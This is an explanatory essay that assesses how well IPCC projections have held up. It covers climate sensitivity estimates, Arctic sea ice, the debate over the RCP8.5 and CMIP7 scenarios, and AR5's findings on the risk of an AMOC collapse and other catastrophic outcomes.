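In August 2026, news outlets covering a study from ETH Zurich reported that the models AR6 had given less weight were the accurate ones. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, wrote that existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. The study's preprint, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), proposed a very likely range of 1.9 to 2.6°C for the transient climate response. Reto Knutti, a member of the team, had helped lead AR5's chapter on long-term climate change.

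Their method is called an emergent constraint. They plotted each model's past warming against its transient climate response, fitted a straight line, and used the line to find the response that matched the measured warming. Earlier researchers had done the same, mostly with temperatures up to 2014, and had ruled out the models that warmed fastest.

Gyuleva and colleagues argued that those years were misleading because natural variability had cooled the surface between 1981 and 2014, partly through a pattern resembling La Niña in the Pacific. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to estimate this variability from maps of surface temperature, then subtracted it from the record. With this correction and data up to 2024, the temperature-based estimate rose by about 0.3°C.

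The second constraint used satellite measurements of sunlight and heat at the top of the atmosphere. Models mostly agree on the net imbalance, perhaps because modellers tune them to it. They differ much more in how its trend divides between increases in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. Models with a strong climate response tend to have large increases in both, and this pattern fitted the satellite data best.

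| Measurement used | Period | Best estimate of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature, unfiltered | 1981–2024 | 1.7°C |
| Surface temperature, filtered | 1981–2024 | 1.8°C |
| Surface temperature, filtered | 2001–2024 | 2.0°C |
| Sunlight and heat at the top of the atmosphere | 2001–2024 | 2.4°C |

The proposed range is the overlap between the temperature and satellite estimates. This method is questionable because the overlap narrows as the estimates disagree more. The upper limit of 2.6°C also depends on using temperatures from 2001 onward, which gives more weight to the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024. Using temperatures from 1981 onward would lower it to 2.3°C, inside AR6's range.

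The team acknowledged that real aerosols may have differed from those in the models, and that all the models may share a bias. When the temperature trend started in 1981, no model matched both it and the satellite trend. When both trends started in 2001, only one family of models did. Aris therefore overstated the finding by saying that the discarded models "were right". The study's upper limit of 2.6°C still excludes the most sensitive models, and the preprint concludes only that it is becoming harder to rule out high sensitivity entirely.

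Other scientists were interested but cautious. Trude Storelvmo of the University of Oslo told Aris the approach seemed sound. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but was not convinced that radiation trends were a good test of models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible and said the recent steep rise in temperature would lead to higher estimates whatever the method. Gyuleva said other evidence would have to confirm the results.

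The headline figure of 3.25°C is probably too high even if the study is right. The middle of the study's new range, 2.25°C, is 25% above AR6's best estimate of 1.8°C, and Aris applied that 25% to all the warming up to 2100. But about 1.4°C of that warming has already happened, so a new estimate of the climate's response doesn't change it. Applying the increase only to the remaining 1.2°C gives a total of about 2.9°C. The official figure of 2.6°C would still be a serious underestimate, but by about half as much as in the article.

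### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its smallest area each September. AR4's models underestimated how fast that minimum was declining. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported in 2007 that September ice had declined by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006, while the models showed an average decline of 2.5%. From 1979, when satellite records begin, the observed decline was 9.1% per decade, compared with 5.4% in the models. In September 2012 the ice reached a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres.

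Some scientists thought the Arctic's summer ice would soon be gone. Peter Wadhams, a physicist at Cambridge, predicted in 2012 that it would collapse by 2015 or 2016. Instead the loss slowed, and the September 2025 minimum was about 4.6 million square kilometres. Mark England and colleagues found in 2025 that September ice had not declined significantly since 2005. Climate models quite often produce pauses of this length during a long-term decline, when natural variability temporarily offsets the effect of warming.

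If natural variability can hide sea ice loss for 20 years, it can also exaggerate it. Some of the rapid decline before 2012 may have been natural, in which case AR4's models were less wrong than they seemed. Attributing the later slowdown to natural variability but all of the earlier gap to model error would be inconsistent. Still, Stroeve's team found that hardly any individual AR4 simulation had lost ice as fast as the Arctic did, so natural variability is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models and the measurements.

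The record for temperature, energy and sea ice is therefore mixed:

| Projection | Result so far |
|---|---|
| FAR, warming | Too high, because of the assumed forcing |
| SAR, warming | Too low |
| TAR, warming | About right, but the test was short |
| AR5, warming for 2016–2035 | Near the top of the range |
| AR6, warming | About right, in the upper part of the range |
| CMIP6 models before AR6's adjustment, warming | Many too high, though recent data fit them better |
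| Climate models, energy imbalance | Too low |
| AR4's models, Arctic ice loss up to 2012 | Too low |
| Later models, Arctic ice loss since 2012 | Slower than the expected long-term trend, but within natural variability |

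## Whether high-emission and high-warming futures get too much attention or too little

Some critics say climate researchers rely too much on RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, the highest emission scenarios in AR5 and AR6, and so make the future look worse than it will probably be. Others say the IPCC makes the future look too good by neglecting warming of 3°C or more. Comparing old projections with measurements can't settle this, because the dispute is about which futures researchers should study.

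### What RCP8.5 assumes

Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as a scenario without climate policy. In it, the population grows quickly, incomes grow slowly and energy efficiency improves only modestly, so people burn a lot of coal. SSP5-8.5 reaches a similar forcing with fewer but richer people. Its emissions rise to 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, about three times today's. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air almost triples, according to *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026). AR6's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 was 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century.

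RCP8.5 was less far-fetched in 2011 than it looks now. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade and the alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Even so, RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the literature. That does not mean it had a 10% chance of happening, because nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, as Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*.

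Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". Many research papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", including *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs. The label is defensible if it only means that governments adopt no climate policies. But readers will take it to mean the expected result of carrying on as before, and about nine in ten no-policy scenarios had lower forcing than RCP8.5.

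### The dispute over its plausibility

The main objection to RCP8.5 is that it assumes too much coal use. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi calculated that it required a fivefold increase by the end of the century, which they considered exceptionally unlikely. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the "business as usual" label was misleading because climate policies and cheaper renewable energy had made such high emissions increasingly implausible.

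Pielke, who has written several critiques of these scenarios with Ritchie, thinks the scenarios have biased the whole field. Pielke says scenario developers included SSP5-8.5 because it was useful to climate modellers, researchers used the scenarios they were given, and IPCC authors summarised the resulting papers. Pielke also accuses the IPCC of presenting the spread across scenarios as if it were a probability distribution. This accusation goes too far, because AR6 gave its scenarios no probabilities and said the likelihood of emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "is considered low". But Pielke is probably right that most readers who see a range of 1.4 to 4.4°C will take it for a forecast.

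Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had closely matched it, and that current policies would keep emissions near its level until mid-century. They wrote, "If RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it." The match with past emissions is weak evidence for the scenario, because a total accumulated over 15 years changes little when annual emissions level off. Annual emissions did level off, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

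A better defence is that natural feedbacks, such as carbon dioxide and methane from warming soils and wetlands, could produce the same forcing with lower human emissions. Most of the models started from greenhouse gas concentrations, so the relevance of their simulations depends on whether the atmosphere could reach those concentrations, whatever the source.

Sarofim and colleagues estimated the chances. They took 10,000 possible emission paths, based on experts' judgements about population, economic growth and emissions, and ran each through about 1,000 versions of a simple climate model:

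| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 above SSP5-8.5's | 0.03% |
| Forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 | 0.5% |
| The same forcing in 2150 | 7% |
| The same forcing in 2300 | 20% |

RCP8.5's forcing is more than ten times as likely as its emissions, though the probability for emissions is uncertain because it depends on just three of the 10,000 paths. A 1 in 200 chance of reaching that forcing by 2100 is still very low. Even with the feedbacks, RCP8.5 doesn't describe where this century is heading, but they do make it a reasonable picture of a bad outcome in the next century.

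Sarofim and colleagues also defend high scenarios as research tools. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variability, so its effects are easier to measure. To study how damage grows with each degree, researchers need simulations that reach high levels of warming, and some of their methods can't extrapolate beyond the highest scenario. These are good reasons to run RCP8.5 in a model, but they don't justify presenting its results as the expected outcome.

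### The scenarios for AR7

In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for the next generation of climate models, CMIP7, dropped the old high-emission scenario, SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that emissions that high "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They proposed seven new scenarios, and the IPCC will assess the results in AR7.

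Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new scenarios and the old ones through the same simple climate model. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the results:

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
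| High-to-Low | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-Low | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The High scenario assumes that governments abandon climate policies, cooperation breaks down and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues say it is not business as usual. The Medium scenario extends the policies in force in 2025, and they also warn against treating it as the most likely future. They also raised the bottom of the range, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest old scenarios had assumed.

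They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they admit is a subjective judgement. They give no probabilities and accept that the real future could fall outside their range. Even the High scenario may be too high, since it involves burning considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, though less than the estimated total that might become extractable. All seven scenarios also leave out any economic damage from climate change, which matters most in the scenarios with the most warming.

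Scientists disagree about how much climate action has improved the outlook. Chris Smith, one of the scenario designers, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that the world had since made it implausible. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current path, because the old scenario was never very likely. No one can check this estimate directly because, as Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* puts it, "we simply do not know the baseline", meaning what emissions would have been without the shift to clean energy. If the estimate is roughly right, people who used RCP8.5 as the expected future were exaggerating, and correcting that exaggeration accounts for more than half of the apparent improvement.

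### How the change was misreported

On 16 May 2026, Donald Trump posted "good riddance" to RCP8.5 and said that the UN's "top climate committee" had just admitted its projections were wrong. The *New York Post* reported that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and a Fox News host claimed that the United Nations had "rescinded all dire predictions" about the climate.

The IPCC had not done this. It did not write the paper, and van Vuuren says the designers treated its input like any other review comment. In a statement on 20 May, the IPCC said that several reports had wrongly attributed the paper to it, and that it does not own these scenarios or the ones in AR6. Trump's supporters were not the only ones confused. A headline in the science magazine Eos described the IPCC as "poised to eliminate" its most extreme scenario. The liberal watchdog Media Matters made the same mistake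 in the title of its list of misleading coverage, *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision to attack climate*.

The more serious error was about what had changed. The designers lowered their assumptions about future emissions, which has no bearing on how much warming a given amount of emissions causes. The *National Review* attacked "climate alarmism" over the paper, but its editors conceded that the explanation could be read as justifying current climate policy.

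The IPCC's answer was correct but somewhat understated its own role. The IPCC doesn't design scenarios, but it decides which results to emphasise, and it included SSP5-8.5 among the five illustrative scenarios in AR6's physical science volume. If that gave readers a distorted picture, the IPCC is partly responsible.

### Counting temperatures in the reports

The evidence for neglect of high warming comes mainly from counting words. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) searched AR5's three volumes and the special reports of 2018 and 2019 for every temperature written in the form "3°C". They compared how often each appeared with its probability if carbon dioxide reached 550 or 700 parts per million (ppm). The concentration was then just above 410 ppm. The probabilities came from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

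| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Less than 1% |

More than half of the temperature mentions were of 1.5°C. That share fell when Jehn and colleagues left out the 2018 report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested.

A search like this picks up many irrelevant temperatures. AR5's volume on impacts mentions 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions is about local warming in the Arctic and another is about the temperature that suits salmon. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions from 5 to 10°C by hand and found that the share about global temperature ranged from none to 57%, depending on the temperature. Many of the mentions of global temperature were about the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. The counts therefore overstate the already thin coverage of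 high warming.

Other limits weaken the conclusion. The probabilities from *Climate Shock* are for eventual warming, while most IPCC projections stop at 2100, before some of that warming would occur. The gap between how often temperatures are mentioned and how likely they are also depends on the concentration of greenhouse gases. Jehn and colleagues found a large gap at 600 ppm, but at 550 ppm the mentions roughly matched the probabilities when the special report on 1.5°C was excluded. According to the International Energy Agency, the policies and plans governments had announced by 2020 would have led to 550 ppm. The argument that high warming is neglected is therefore much stronger for someone who expects those plans to fail.

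Counting mentions of temperatures also misses studies that name a scenario instead. A study of harvests under RCP8.5 is about a world more than 4°C warmer, even if it never gives that number. Critics of the counts have pointed out that much impacts research uses RCP8.5. The team responded that it had also counted scenario names, and that mentions of RCP8.5 rose by only about 10% between AR5 and AR6, a far smaller change than the shift in temperature mentions. This difference shows that the two counts measure different things, but it doesn't show which better reflects what scientists study.

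*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, 2022) extended the count to all six assessments. It found that the first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C, while AR5 and AR6 concentrated on lower temperatures. Only 14% of the temperature mentions in AR6 were above 2°C, although current policies lead to more warming than that.

The simpler explanation in the 2021 paper is that researchers studied the targets policymakers asked about. This fits the timing, since governments adopted the 2°C goal in 2010 and added 1.5°C in 2015. The paper also suggests the least-drama hypothesis as a possible reason, but that doesn't explain why the reports gave higher temperatures about equal space before 2010.

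### How a moderate path can lead to high warming

Both criticisms can be right, because emissions don't determine warming on their own. For carbon dioxide alone, a simple formula gives the eventual warming:

warming = climate sensitivity × number of doublings of carbon dioxide

The number of doublings is log₂(C ÷ 280), where C is the concentration in ppm and 280 is the level before industrialisation. Suppose a moderate path ends at 560 ppm, which is one doubling, and a higher path ends at 706 ppm, which is one and a third:

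| Path | Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, 560 ppm | 3°C | 3°C |
| Moderate, 560 ppm | 4°C | 4°C |
| Higher, 706 ppm | 3°C | 4°C |
| Higher, 706 ppm | 4°C | 5.3°C |

The moderate path with a high climate sensitivity ends up as warm as the higher path with an average one. Ruling out the higher path because nobody will burn that much coal therefore doesn't rule out 4°C of warming. The moderate path still has about a one in six chance of reaching it, because 4°C is the top of AR6's likely range for sensitivity. Feedbacks could add to the risk by pushing the CO2 concentration above 560 ppm without extra human emissions.

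Hausfather's results show the same overlap for this century. The Medium scenario emits little more than half as much carbon dioxide as the old SSP3-7.0, but its warming range extends to 3.9°C, above SSP3-7.0's central estimate of 3.7°C. The Medium scenario's chance of passing 4°C rises from about 3% by 2100 to about 25% by 2150. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the IAMC, the consortium of scenario modellers, points out that warming under the High scenario could exceed 4°C even by 2100.

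A paper that presents the damage under RCP8.5 as the expected result of current policies therefore exaggerates, and a report that skips 4°C because RCP8.5 is implausible leaves out a real risk. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by describing impacts at each level of warming and estimating separately how likely that level is. This may be harder in AR7 for the highest levels of warming, because the new scenarios will produce fewer simulations of a very hot world by 2100. The scenarios' designers have asked modelling groups to continue every run to at least 2150, by which time the High scenario has about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C and a 20% chance of reaching 5°C.

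## What the Fifth Assessment Report says about catastrophic outcomes

Knowing the chance of 4°C of warming doesn't tell anyone how bad a 4°C world would be. People who ask whether the IPCC warns of catastrophe also mean different things by the word:

- An abrupt or irreversible change in part of the climate system, such as a collapse of the AMOC, the Atlantic current system.
- Severe harm in particular regions, such as repeated harvest failures or heat in which nobody can work outdoors.
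- A global catastrophe that kills a large share of the world's people or wrecks the economy almost everywhere.
- Human extinction.

A catastrophic outcome can mean a large change in the climate system, severe regional harm or a threat to civilisation, and one of these can happen without the others. The Arctic could lose its summer ice within a decade without causing a famine anywhere, and a famine can kill millions without threatening civilisation. AR5 deals mainly with changes in the climate system, which Working Group I assessed, and with severe regional harm, which Working Group II assessed.

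### Nine abrupt or irreversible changes

In chapter 12 of the physical science volume, Collins and colleagues listed nine possible changes in a table. They called a change abrupt if it takes a few decades or less, lasts for at least a few decades and causes substantial disruption. They called it irreversible if recovery would take much longer than the change itself. All their judgements apply to the 21st century and to the scenarios in the chapter:

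| Change | Judgement for the 21st century | Abrupt? | Recovery if the forcing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC collapse | Rapid transition very unlikely (high confidence) | Yes | Unknown |
| Ice sheet collapse | Near-complete loss of Greenland or West Antarctica exceptionally unlikely (high confidence) | No | Not for millennia |
| Carbon release from permafrost | Permafrost may become a net source of greenhouse gases (low confidence) | No | Not for millennia |
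| Methane release from hydrates | Catastrophic release very unlikely (high confidence) | Yes | Not for millennia |
| Tropical forest dieback | Low confidence in projections of large-scale collapse | Yes | Within centuries |
| Boreal forest dieback | Low confidence in projections of large-scale collapse | Yes | Within centuries |
| Loss of Arctic summer sea ice | Nearly ice-free Septembers likely before mid-century under high scenarios such as RCP8.5 (medium confidence) | Yes | Years to decades |
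| Long droughts | Low confidence in projected changes in how often they occur and how long they last | Yes | Years to decades |
| Monsoon collapse | Low confidence in projections of a collapse | Yes | Years to decades |

Only four of the nine entries include a probability. "Low confidence in projections" of a forest collapse means that Collins and colleagues didn't trust the projections, not that they thought a collapse improbable. The two are easy to confuse in the monsoon entry. In the chapter's text, they called an abrupt switch to a dry Indian monsoon "unlikely" this century, partly because greenhouse gases and air pollution affect the rains in opposite ways. Their table gives only the low confidence rating, so it is less reassuring than the text.

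The ice sheet entry covers only near-complete disintegration. A different chapter covers the partial Antarctic collapse that could add several tenths of a metre to sea level by 2100, but gives no probability for it.

### "Very unlikely" in this century

AR5 called an AMOC collapse by 2100 "very unlikely", which allows a chance of up to 10%. For the time after 2100, Collins and colleagues called a collapse only "unlikely" in the scenarios they considered, which allows up to 33%. They had low confidence in any assessment that far ahead and could not exclude a collapse if strong warming continued.

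Suppose the chance of an AMOC collapse is 10% before 2100 and, if the AMOC survives until then, 33% afterwards. The chance of a collapse at some point is then 10% + (90% × 33%), or about 40%, which is too high to call very unlikely. This figure is the highest the wording allows, not an estimate, and the true chance could be close to zero.

The Summary for Policymakers kept the chapter's judgment that a collapse is "very unlikely" in the 21st century and its warning that a later collapse could not be excluded, but dropped the judgment that a collapse after 2100 is "unlikely". On this point the summary is less reassuring than the chapter, contrary to the common complaint that governments weaken all of the IPCC's warnings.

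A collapse can also begin in one century and finish in the next. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a climate model simulation of RCP8.5 in which the collapse began around 2060, but the flow took roughly another hundred years to become very weak. In that simulation, measurements in 2100 might show an AMOC that was weakened but still running, so AR5's entry would look correct even though the collapse was already under way.

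The table also refers only to a "rapid" transition. In two of the models available for AR5, the AMOC eventually shut down, but gradually.

### Why the authors were confident, and why AR6 was less so

Collins and colleagues expected the AMOC to weaken over the century by 11% under RCP2.6 (range 1 to 24%) and by 34% under RCP8.5 (12 to 54%). They had low confidence in these amounts. They reasoned that an abrupt collapse would require the AMOC to be far more sensitive than in current models, or Greenland to melt much faster than in even the most aggressive projections.

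This reasoning depends on the models, and the same chapter gives reasons to distrust them. The previous generation of models appeared to make the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) too stable. Observations suggested that the real AMOC could settle into either a strong state or a collapsed one. Most of the newer models behaved this way in the RCP simulations, which reduced the problem, but none included an ice sheet that could respond to warming and release meltwater.

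The Fifth Assessment Report also excluded a model called FIO-ESM. The model cooled much of the Northern Hemisphere under all the RCPs, even the lowest, possibly because its AMOC weakened strongly. There was not enough output from the model to judge whether this was realistic. That is a fair reason to exclude it, though it meant leaving out an alarming result.

In AR6, the IPCC gave no probability, only medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) traces this weaker statement to AR6's concern that model errors make the AMOC too stable, and adds that the models leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland. By AR6's standard, AR5 was too confident about a low-probability outcome.

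### What researchers have found about the AMOC since AR6

The biggest change concerns the period after 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues collected all the available simulations that ran to 2300 or 2500 using AR6's generation of models. They counted the northern AMOC as shut down if less than 6 sverdrups (Sv, or million cubic metres a second) of water flowed at the depth where the circulation used to be strongest, and almost none flowed north below the surface layer. The AMOC now carries about 17 Sv.

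Under SSP5-8.5, the northern AMOC shut down in all nine models. It also shut down in two of the nine under SSP1-2.6, a low-emission scenario. There were only two models for the intermediate SSP2-4.5. The northern AMOC shut down in 2 of one model's 14 runs, which differed only in their starting conditions, and in none of the other model's 5 runs.

In every extended run in which the AMOC fell below about 10 Sv by 2100, it later shut down. Drijfhout and colleagues applied this threshold to runs that end in 2100 to estimate how many were heading for a shutdown. Drijfhout (2025), *Corrigendum*, corrects the totals in the original paper's last paragraph to 70% of model runs under SSP5-8.5, 37% under SSP2-4.5 and 25% under SSP1-2.6.

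These percentages are not probabilities for the real ocean, and the figures for the lower scenarios extend a rule from a few models to many others. But the result for SSP5-8.5 is hard to reconcile with AR5's judgement that a collapse after 2100 was unlikely in its scenarios, which included RCP8.5. Few experts now expect such high emissions, but this doesn't resolve the conflict, because AR5's judgement was conditional on the scenario.

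The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. Armstrong McKay (2022) put the threshold for an AMOC collapse at about 4°C, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. Van Westen and colleagues doubt that any single threshold exists. They raised carbon dioxide in the same model at three different rates:

| Increase in carbon dioxide | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm a year | AMOC still stable at 5.5°C of warming |
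| 2.5 ppm a year | Collapse begins at about 2.0°C |
| 5.0 ppm a year | Collapse begins at about 2.0°C |

Carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 2.6 ppm a year. Water in the north can still sink when the increase is slow, because the surface and the deep ocean become less dense at the same rate. A fast increase makes the surface water less dense first, so it stops sinking.

The team had added a large amount of fresh water to the North Atlantic in the model to offset the model's tendency to keep the AMOC too stable. With a smaller amount, the AMOC recovered under RCP4.5 instead of collapsing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that speed matters than that 2°C is the danger point.

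In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match the real ocean and found that the AMOC would weaken by 42 to 58% by 2100 under SSP2-4.5, according to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even "Moderate" Emissions* (2026). The unweighted average of the models was about 32%. Portmann told Science News, in *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good*, that most of the uncertainty came from differences between models, not from future emissions.

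Researchers usually define an AMOC collapse as an 80% drop in flow, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), so losing half the flow would not count as one. But a 42 to 58% cut from today's 17 Sv would leave 7 to 10 Sv, roughly the level at which the AMOC went on to shut down in Drijfhout's simulations. Combining the two studies is crude, since each model starts from a different strength. If both are right, though, a moderate scenario could lead to a shutdown after 2100.

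Other scientists are less worried about the near term. Geoff Vallis of the University of Exeter, quoted by Morrison on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, said that theory and the latest models made an imminent collapse unlikely, and he saw no sign in the simulations that a tipping point was close. His view is consistent with the findings of Drijfhout's team, in which the shutdowns come after 2100.

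Researchers also disagree on whether the AMOC has already weakened. Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, reviews several kinds of evidence and concludes that they strongly support a past and continuing slowdown. The question was the most contentious one at a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. According to the workshop report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), the experts broadly agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural swings. They also agreed that the AMOC will weaken, but not on whether it could tip under realistic warming.

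A system that is losing stability takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Some researchers look for this statistical warning, called critical slowing down, in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) found no sign of it in a North Atlantic temperature index in any of 27 climate models, although measurements of the real ocean do show it. The real AMOC may therefore be less stable than the simulated ones. However, the workshop participants broadly agreed that these statistical warnings are not yet reliable enough to use, partly because of false alarms.

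The strength of the current is also a poor guide to whether it will collapse. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2026) describes two ocean-model simulations that started with nearly the same flow, 7.6 and 7.2 Sv. Both dropped below 4 Sv within five years, then one recovered and the other collapsed. The paper suggests monitoring the exchange of heat and fresh water at the surface instead, which better indicated the outcome. The model had a fixed atmosphere and fixed sea ice, so the real ocean may behave differently.

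AR5's judgement about this century is still defensible, though high confidence in it is no longer justified. Its judgement about later centuries now looks too reassuring.

### Later findings on the other entries

Concern increased most clearly between AR5 and AR6 over permafrost. The models available for AR5 agreed on little except that permafrost might become a net source of carbon. AR6 concluded with high confidence that thawing would release carbon, but had low confidence in how much. It estimated the equivalent of 14 to 175 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, so each degree would add between four months' and a little over four years' worth of emissions. That would make climate targets harder to meet, but it is far from runaway warming. *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (climatetippingpoints.info,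 2021) notes that IPCC projections now include such feedbacks, though often in simplified form.

Methane hydrates are ice-like solids that trap methane under the seabed and in frozen ground. Collins and colleagues pointed out that rising seas increase the pressure on hydrates under the seabed, which partly offsets the destabilizing effect of warming. They expected hydrates to add a little warming this century and possibly more over many thousands of years. The Sixth Assessment Report also judged it very unlikely that hydrates would noticeably change the path of emissions this century.

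AR5 did not establish whether drought, fire and deforestation together would turn the Amazon forest into sparser vegetation. One uncertainty was how much extra carbon dioxide helps trees cope with drought. In AR6, the IPCC had only low confidence that deforestation and warming were raising the chance of a shift to a dry state this century, but high confidence that the chance of crossing some regional threshold, such as forest dieback, increases with warming. Armstrong McKay put the threshold at about 3.5°C for the Amazon, with a range of 2 to 6°C, and at about 4°C for dieback of the southern boreal forest. These estimates are too uncertain to identify a particular temperature as safe.

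AR6 projected, with medium confidence, that monsoon rainfall would increase worldwide. *Future Global Climate* (Marotzke, Bala and colleagues, 2021) linked an abrupt change in the monsoons to a collapse of the AMOC. A table with one row for each danger does not show such connections, even though an AMOC collapse would mean reassessing the monsoon entry too.

The loss of summer Arctic sea ice is the only entry that AR5 rates as likely. It projects nearly ice-free Septembers, at least five in a row, before mid-century under RCP8.5. AR6 projects that the Arctic will likely be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050 under all five of its main scenarios, including those with lower emissions. The ice has declined little since 2005, so the timing is uncertain. Neither report found good evidence of a tipping point beyond which the loss of summer ice would be unstoppable.

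### Severe harm to people and ecosystems

*Climate Change 2014* (Field, Barros and colleagues, 2014), Working Group II's summary for AR5, contains most of the alarming findings about people. It usually gives warming relative to 1986–2005, which leaves out the roughly 0.6°C of warming before then.

AR5 expressed high confidence that a large fraction of land and freshwater species faced a greater risk of extinction during and after this century under every RCP, but it did not quantify that fraction. AR4 had given medium confidence to an increased risk for about 20 to 30% of the species assessed if warming exceeded 1.5 to 2.5°C, and models suggested the loss of 40 to 70% above about 3.5°C. AR5's summary left out such figures because studies disagreed about how many species were at risk and how soon they would disappear. AR6 later put 3 to 29% of the land species assessed at very high risk of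 extinction at 3°C. These lower figures suggest that repeating AR4's numbers in AR5 would have overstated the danger.

AR5 also finds a high risk of abrupt and irreversible changes in regional ecosystems this century under medium- and high-emissions scenarios. It assigns medium confidence to this finding overall and for the Arctic's forests and tundra, but low confidence for the Amazon. *IPCC AR5 Working Group II Highlights*, a summary by the American think tank C2ES, lists both regions under "high risk" without the confidence ratings, so its readers can't tell that the finding for the Amazon is less certain.

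Field and colleagues expected local warming of 2°C or more to reduce wheat, rice and maize harvests if farmers did not adapt, though some places might benefit. About 10% of the projections for 2030 to 2049 showed yields falling by more than 25%, and another 10% showed them rising by more than 10%. Field and colleagues had high confidence that global warming of around 4°C, combined with growing demand, would pose "large risks to food security globally and regionally".

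AR5 projects with high confidence that by 2100, under RCP8.5, heat and humidity would interfere with growing food and other outdoor work in some areas for parts of the year. Its chapter on health cites an estimate that, under the same scenario, labour capacity in the hottest months would fall to 60% by 2100 and below 40% by 2200.

The Fifth Assessment Report is more tentative about conflict. It states with medium confidence that climate change can indirectly increase the risk of civil war and violence between groups by worsening known causes such as poverty and economic shocks. It does not estimate how many more wars might result.

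### The reasons for concern

To combine so many different harms, Working Group II uses five "reasons for concern", a framework that goes back to the TAR. For each one, the authors judge how the risk grows with warming:

| Reason for concern | Risk in AR5 | Warming above 1986–2005 | Approximate warming above the late nineteenth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs | Very high for many | 2°C | 2.6°C |
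| Extreme weather | High | 1°C | 1.6°C |
| Uneven distribution of harm | High | Above 2°C | Above 2.6°C |
| Total harm worldwide | High | Around 3°C | 3.6°C |
| Large-scale singular events | High | Above 3°C | Above 3.6°C |

"Large-scale singular events" are changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. The Fifth Assessment Report rated this risk as high above 3°C, mainly because of the potential for a large and irreversible rise in sea level.

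The first three levels in the table are below 2.9°C, Hausfather's estimate of warming by 2100 if governments keep their 2025 policies. The other two are above it but within the estimate's uncertainty range, which extends to 3.9°C. So by AR5's standards, the world would face high risks in most categories on its current path, not only under RCP8.5.

AR6 set the danger levels at lower temperatures than AR5 did. It found that all five risks would become very high somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C of warming, whereas AR5 included a very high level for only two. These levels are expert judgements, so no measurement can show that AR5's were wrong, but scientists who looked at eight more years of evidence thought the same amount of warming was more dangerous.

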